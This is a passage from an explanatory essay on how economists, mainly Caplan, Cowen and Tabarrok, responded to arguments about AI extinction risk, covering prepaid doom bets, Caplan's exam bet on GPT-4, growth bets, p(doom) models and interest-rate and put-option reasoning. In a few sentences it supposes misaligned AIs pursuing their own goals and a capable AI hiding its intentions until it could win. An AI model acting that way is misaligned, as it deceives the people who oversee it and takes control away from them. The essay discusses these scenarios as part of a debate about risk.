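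But both men can move money between the present and 2030 in other ways. If Yudkowsky has savings, he can spend $100 of them now, which costs him $129 in 2030 if the world survives and nothing if it ends. The bet costs him $200 if the world survives, so spending his savings is the better choice however likely he thinks doom is.

The same problem arises if he has no savings and would have to borrow. The end of the world would cancel a bank loan too, so his decision depends on the interest rate and not on his beliefs about AI. At 6 percent real interest, he would owe $213 in 2030 on a $100 loan, so he gains from the bet even if doom is impossible. At 4 percent he would owe $167, so he should refuse the bet even if he is sure of doom.

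Caplan's side of the bet reveals just as little. If he would otherwise have saved his $100 until 2030, the end of the world would make those savings worthless too. The bet pays him more than saving at 2 percent if the world survives and no less if it doesn't, so he should accept it at any probability of doom, provided Yudkowsky repays him. One reader pointed out that lenders also have to consider the risk of default. A one-in-ten chance of it would cut Caplan's expected return from 5.5 to about 4.6 percent.

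Another reader, who goes by entirelyuseless, described a more informative bet. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Hardly anyone would agree to repay a hundred times as much just to borrow $10. Unless Yudkowsky accepted the bet as a joke or a gesture, his acceptance suggests he thought such an AI was very unlikely to be created, or very unlikely to leave the world intact.

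### Should people who expect doom borrow heavily?

On 21 April 2026 Caplan announced a second prepaid bet, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in the post), who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The money now doubles in about three years and eight months, a real interest rate of roughly 21 percent. Few people would accept that rate for a small loan if they had an alternative, so Colbourn probably agreed for some reason other than needing the money.

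Colbourn had given his reasons two years earlier, when he made a larger bet of the same kind with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. Grilo describes it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and would probably be fatal, but he said he bet mainly to show that he meant what he said. He would count the bet as a success if the publicity persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

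Caplan ended his 2026 post by taunting AI doomers, saying he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

People discussing Grilo's bet had already given several answers. Colbourn could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. Commenters observed that a person who sets aside enough money to repay a debt gains little by borrowing, because they could have spent that money instead. Borrowing with no intention of repaying would be dishonest, and Colbourn compared it to the short-term selfishness he blamed for the danger from AI.

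Caplan's taunt is also aimed at people who are nearly certain of doom, and many who worry about AI are not. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 50 or 60 percent in that discussion. At those odds, someone who borrows several years' income has a 40 to 50 percent chance of surviving with a ruinous debt. Most lenders also want monthly payments from the start, so the borrower would have to begin paying before the predicted end.

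His point still has some force against people who say doom is almost certain within a few years. They should at least save less for old age. But many of them want money mainly to prevent the disaster, and spending it on holidays would not help with that.

### The exam bet

Caplan's best-known AI bet was about how well AI could do on his exams, which he could measure. His colleague Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and he concluded that Tabarrok was wrong.

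Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered to bet on future models. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. If it earns an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett loses the $500 he paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok.

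OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Barnett tried it on the exam ChatGPT had nearly failed and gave it 66 points in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan graded it himself in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, since he had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029.

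Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post, which included the answers, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. To be safe, he tested the model on an exam for a new course, for which he had never written an exam before. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), Caplan called the model "the real deal" and compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed once he had touched the wounds.

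Caplan did not concede the bet, and in March 2023 he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (Metaculus, 2024) still described him as undefeated, and no formal concession is known since then. Two good results do not meet the bet's condition of five out of six, but today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and he will almost certainly lose once he gives them the exams.

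The episode counts against Caplan's use of base rates to judge AI's abilities, and he quickly accepted that. It didn't change his mind about extinction, and he still dismissed the idea with a "Bah!" in 2026. He can consistently hold both views, since a very capable AI need not be dangerous. But his main objection to superintelligence in 2013 was that he saw no sign of it, and that objection is weaker now that machines have improved much faster than he predicted.

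### Bets on economic upheaval

Caplan made a second bet with Barnett in July 2023, this time on economic growth. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he cited the same bottlenecks he had raised against *The Age of Em*. He thought the political bottlenecks were the worst, because builders can wait a decade for permits and regulation has held back nuclear power for as long as it has existed. Barnett reasoned, as Hanson had about ems, that copied workers can multiply much faster than people.

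Caplan asked how world output could more than double in a year under such rules. The bet requires much less growth, because Barnett wins if output grows by 30 percent. A reader also suggested that countries that refused to change their rules might lose out to countries that changed theirs.

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad, so he wins if output either quadruples or halves.

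In August 2026 Tabarrok publicized a much larger bet in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American growth would be very fast, and the economist Ben Moll and a partner bet against them. Tabarrok is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", but he thought both sides of this one were sincere. He did not take part, though he said he would side with Moll.

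| Bet | Condition for upheaval | Deadline | Stakes against and for upheaval | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Barnett | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $2,000 and $500, both in 2023 shares | 20% |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output at least four times, or at most half, that of 2024 | End of 2044 | $5,000 and $1,000 | 17% |
| Moll's side and MacAskill's side | US output per person 15% above its previous peak within a year | End of 2033 | $240,000 and $60,000 | 20% |

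The break-even chance is the probability at which neither side expects to gain. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he expects to gain if he thinks the chance of upheaval is more than one in six. These bets are a better measure of beliefs than the prepaid ones, because no money changes hands for years and so neither side is getting a loan. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right.

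Quadrupling output in twenty years requires average growth of about 7.2 percent a year. At 3 percent, output would reach only 1.8 times its starting level. Caplan judges the outcome himself and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, even if misaligned AIs are making things in space for their own purposes. But the bet is void if either man dies before it is settled, so Karnofsky collects nothing if AI kills everyone. He could win the "famine" half only through a disaster that both men survived. The bet therefore measures how much they expect AI to change the economy, but gives almost no evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

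### Do bets reveal what people believe?

Cowen's main criticism of betting came after he lost a bet to Caplan. He had predicted that American unemployment would not fall below 5 percent in the next twenty years. He would pay Caplan $10 if it did, and Caplan would pay him $1 in 2033 if it did not. Caplan (2016) reported in *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler* that the rate reached 4.9 percent in January 2016, barely two years into the bet.

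Cowen replied that bets lock people into positions and make them root for an outcome. He thought the result then becomes a contest for status, and the winner celebrates instead of thinking. He saw the episode as an example, because Caplan took his victory as proof that labour markets recover quickly, while weak wages suggested they had not.

Caplan answered each point, saying that bets make people state clearly what they think and that a loss gives them a reason to doubt it. He argued that rooting for an outcome does no harm if the bettors cannot influence it. Pundits who never specify what would prove them wrong can celebrate all the time, and he thought that much worse than a bettor's occasional victory lap. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson sided with Caplan and compared Cowen's complaint to the claim that shoe sellers would all be honest if no money were involved.

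In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, a later post on Bet On It, Caplan wrote that Cowen thinks bets have no value as evidence. Cowen also argues that people with real foresight should take positions in financial markets instead.

The exam bet gives some support to both men. Its terms were so clear that Caplan recognized his mistake within three months, and he announced it without being asked. But he kept the bet going in the hope of winning by luck, which he would have had no reason to do if he had only written an essay.

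Caplan's winning streak, which stood at 24 when he accepted Barnett's offer, is also less impressive than it sounds. The statistics blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* notes that people often bet to make a point or for fun, and that the public hears about only some bets. The number of wins also means little without the odds. If Caplan had a 97 percent chance of winning each bet, he would win 24 in a row about half the time. A reader on Econlib (2017) added that fourteen wins on one subject would show more expertise than wins spread across fourteen subjects. Few of Caplan's bets before 2023 had anything to do with AI, so although his record is good evidence that he chooses bets carefully, it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

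## How did Cowen and Tabarrok respond to the doom arguments?

Caplan thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction and bet accordingly. Cowen doubted that anyone could put a useful probability on extinction. He explained why in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

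Cowen began with history, writing that most living Americans have known only American dominance and a lack of radical technological change. He thought that AI was about to bring such change and that wars might end the dominance. In his view, hardly anyone was ready for this, and most reactions to AI, hopeful or fearful, were ways of coping.

Cowen argued that people can predict the effects of a radical technology a short way ahead, but not over the medium or long term. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or Mao's Little Red Book, and nobody at the start of the fossil-fuel era knew what it would bring. He therefore recommended radical agnosticism about AI, which treats extinction as "a distant possibility", like every other specific scenario.

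Cowen also explained why clever people argue themselves into expecting doom. He argued that destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is short and clear, while nobody can describe in advance how a whole society will adapt. He thought people become more pessimistic the longer they reason from a blank slate, and that their "inner Hayekian" should pull them back. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that each person holds only a small part of a society's knowledge, so no one can plan or predict the whole.

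Cowen wrote that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that staying on the ground was not an option. The calm was ending anyway, he argued, so people should at least gain something from the disruption. He thought AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, so he thought waiting would mean facing a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

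Cowen did support alignment research, as he would support improving any technology. He had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of arguing that nobody knows what will happen, so everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he too thought humanity would probably survive. But he argued that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, people would not be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

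He considered whether base rates could support the argument. The risk looks near zero if AI is compared to past major inventions, none of which has killed humanity, but near 100 percent if it is compared to more intelligent human species, which have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen had not given. Hanson's outside view also needs such an argument and lacks one.

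Counting scenarios doesn't show that the risk is low either. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with a 1 percent chance. If one ends in extinction, the risk is 1 percent, and if 20 do, it is 20 percent. Cowen's premise that every possible future is unlikely is true in both cases, so it gives no reason to expect the lower figure.

Alexander made a similar mistake when he wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. Someone who knows nothing about the starship cannot give a 50 percent chance to each of three outcomes (it kills everyone, it enslaves everyone, it flies past), because only one of them can happen and the chances would add up to 150 percent. Knowing nothing is not enough to justify Cowen's calm or any particular estimate of doom.

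Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger known for long commentaries on AI, answered Cowen's post almost line by line. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every other technology but thought AI was different because it was more than a tool. He expected that if people built minds that were smarter and faster than their own and could be copied and given goals, those minds would take control of the future in one way or another. Someone who saw early humans master fire could not have predicted steam engines, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

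In the example with invented numbers, Mowshowitz's view would be that most of the 100 futures end badly, whatever their details. This answers Cowen directly, but it needs its own support. Mowshowitz argued that most possible arrangements of the world, and most possible goals, would be worthless by human standards, so a true agnostic should expect the worst. But developers train an AI on human writing and reward behaviour that people want, so they do not pick its goals at random. Nobody yet knows how far this training would determine the goals of a much more capable system.

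### Which of Cowen's premises survive

Cowen was right that people are bad at predicting the detailed effects of inventions. The best defence of his empiricism comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued that people learn what causes what from experience and cannot work it out by reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and others who theorized about AI before today's systems existed mostly imagined a different kind of machine. Long arguments are also fragile, because small chances of error at each step add up, as in Hanson's six-step case against foom. Experiments on real models can expose such errors, so Cowen could fund alignment research while rejecting the doom arguments without contradicting himself.

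However, uncertainty should raise very low estimates of the chance of doom as well as lower very high ones. If there is a one-in-ten chance that future experiments will justify a 20 percent estimate, today's estimate should be at least 2 percent. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent, which would justify very different precautions.

His claim that long argument breeds pessimism is plausible, though he offered no evidence for it. It gives people a reason to check how they reached their beliefs, but it does not show that those beliefs are false. People may also struggle to take seriously a disaster that has never happened.

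Cowen's prediction that the technological calm would end has held up well, but it does not settle how fast to develop AI. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone has to board a plane eventually, they should work on airline safety first. Cowen's worry about China also has some force. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind, so a much longer pause by America alone could lose it the lead. But keeping the lead would not make AI any safer. Mowshowitz gave the example of American AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and Chinese AI with a 75 percent chance. America might then be right to race, but the odds would still be terrible. In March 2026, Cowen was still warning against slowing down in his Free Press column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*.

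### Formal models and published papers

In 2023 Cowen also asked why people who feared AI had not put their case into formal models and published it in refereed journals, as climate scientists do. Building a formal model requires stating every assumption, and referees may catch mistakes that sympathetic readers miss.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer such a model. The two economists break the probability of doom into four parts:

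*p*(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, *p*₄ is the chance that it later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. Growiec and Prettner set all four at 50 percent, which they call "radical agnosticism", and get about a 19 percent chance of doom. But Cowen's agnosticism does not require assigning a 50 percent chance to each step.

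Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of doom a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept for the chance of much faster growth, without trying to predict whether doom will happen. In one example, the economy grows at 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that welfare has a ceiling, the planner would accept only a 0.28 percent chance.

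That low figure depends heavily on how they scale consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which puts people so close to the ceiling that further growth adds almost nothing. If people consumed 30 times the minimum, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 11 percent.

The paper formally meets Cowen's demand, since it has an explicit model and the April 2026 version includes thanks to two reviewers and an editor. But it cannot show that doom is likely, because its probabilities are assumptions. The model also makes no predictions that can be compared with measurements, as the temperatures in climate models can. Cowen also has no such model for his own view that doom is a distant possibility.

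### What interest rates can show

Cowen dislikes personal bets but puts more trust in market prices. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, he recommended an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argued that investors expecting transformative AI soon would push up long-term interest rates, whether they expected it to bring riches or extinction. Rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low after inflation, so they concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

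Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, developed the argument from a standard formula. With extinction risk written separately, it is:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γ* × *g* + *δ*

The real interest rate, *r*, is what lenders earn after inflation. Impatience, *ρ*, is the extra return people want for waiting a year. Consumption grows at rate *g*, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The yearly risk of extinction is *δ*.

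Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. She will want more interest if she expects to be much richer next year, because the repayment will matter less to her then. She will also want more if everyone may be dead by then. The same expectations make people more eager to borrow, either to spend future riches early or to spend while they can. With fewer willing lenders and more willing borrowers, the interest rate rises.

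In the table, *ρ* is 1 percent and *γ* is 1. Chow and colleagues give the cases without extinction risk, and the other two are invented.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| A 20% chance of extinction over thirty years | 1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| A 50% chance of extinction over ten years | 1% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
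| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |

On this formula, low rates are strong evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth or a high chance of doom within a decade. They are much weaker evidence about a 20 percent risk over thirty years, which would raise rates by 0.7 points, because rates often move that much for other reasons.

Even explosive growth might not raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, money may stay valuable to them however rich they become. Rates can also fall if people save in case they lose out. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025),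 the prospect of transformative AI raises rates. Low rates are hard to interpret without knowing which model is closer to the truth.

Low spending on safety is also hard to interpret. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. People might therefore spend little on prevention even if they thought the danger was large.

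### The challenge to buy puts

According to an essay reposted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), Cowen was also arguing by November 2024 that people who fear AI should act on their beliefs by shorting the market, which means taking a position that pays off when prices fall.

The science writer Tom Chivers objected that shorting would probably lose money because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously. If AI instead killed everyone, which he thought less likely, the winnings would be useless. Cowen replied in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, that worriers could keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put lets its owner sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current one, the put is cheap and pays only after a large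 fall. Cowen thought most bad scenarios included a period of visible catastrophe in which people could cash in. He suspected that worriers did not buy puts because, deep down, they did not expect things to be so bad.

Some readers expected AI to take over before anyone noticed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen found it odd that they could see the danger coming but thought the market would not, even as incidents piled up. This is a good reply to people who expect a series of worsening disasters, but it is weaker against those who think a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win. They can foresee the danger without expecting earlier incidents, just as an engineer can conclude from the plans that a bridge will collapse without warning.

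Cowen added that if the world ended suddenly, people who had bought puts out of their savings would have given up no consumption. That is true, but they would also pay for the puts if the world survived and no crash came. If, for example, protection cost $1 a year and paid $20 in a crash, it would break even at a 5 percent yearly chance of a crash. A person who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction over twenty years faces a yearly risk of about 1.1 percent, so fear of extinction alone would not justify the purchase, even if a crash always came first. A person who sees a 50 percent chance within five years faces a yearly risk of about 13 percent, and should buy if a crash has at least a 40 percent chance of coming first.

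Failing to buy puts is therefore weak evidence that someone's fears are insincere, unless that person expects doom very soon and expects markets to fall first.

In September, Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI had mostly given him bullish investment advice. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or take a job at Anthropic that paid partly in stock. Some recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a lot. Yglesias explained that they expect AI to transform the economy and also see some chance that it kills everyone. The transformation matters more to an investor. The opposing investment view is that AI is a bubble.

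Yglesias predicted that this would not satisfy Cowen, who had rejected such answers in August. Cowen argued that shares usually earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong, so holding them proves little. This objection applies to Nvidia shares but not to the calls, which expire worthless unless the market rises enough. People who buy calls risk money on their belief in an AI boom, though not on their fear of extinction. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' view was not easier to distinguish from optimism.

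### Cowen on AI's power and its effect on growth

Cowen dismisses doom even though he thinks AI is powerful. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence (AGI). His March 2026 monograph is about marginalism, the economic approach that explains choices by the costs and benefits of small changes. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes its final chapter, on why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. In an August 2026 column, Cowen wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He thought some leading AI companies might go bankrupt, but expected the technology to keep advancing, as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

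His growth forecast is much more modest. In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicted that AI would raise annual growth from about 2 to about 2.5 percent because of human bottlenecks. Faster analysis does not shorten a five-year clinical trial or make a planning board meet more often. He expected AI to change jobs and status radically without causing mass unemployment, and to create new work running experiments and gathering data for it. He also called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

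An extra half point of annual growth would make the economy about 10 percent larger after twenty years than it would otherwise be. In a simple model, AI could achieve that by taking over about a tenth of all work, if the people it replaced moved into the remaining jobs and became no more productive there. That is a small effect for a technology Cowen considers AGI, but it is consistent with low interest rates, because the extra growth would add only about half a point to the rates in the table.

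The forecast fits less well with his radical agnosticism. In 2023, Cowen allowed for short-term predictions, but AI's contribution to growth over many years is at least a medium-term question. If he can infer slow growth from general facts about institutions, others can try to infer danger from general facts about AI. Their arguments may be worse than his, but he cannot dismiss them just because the future is hard to predict.

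### Tabarrok's position

Tabarrok has written little about whether AI could cause human extinction, and sharing a blog with Cowen does not mean he shares Cowen's view. He has been clearer about what AI can do, in his remark to Caplan about their students, and about how fast the economy will grow, where he sided with Moll. Neither view implies much about extinction, since an AI could become dangerous without first producing an economic boom.
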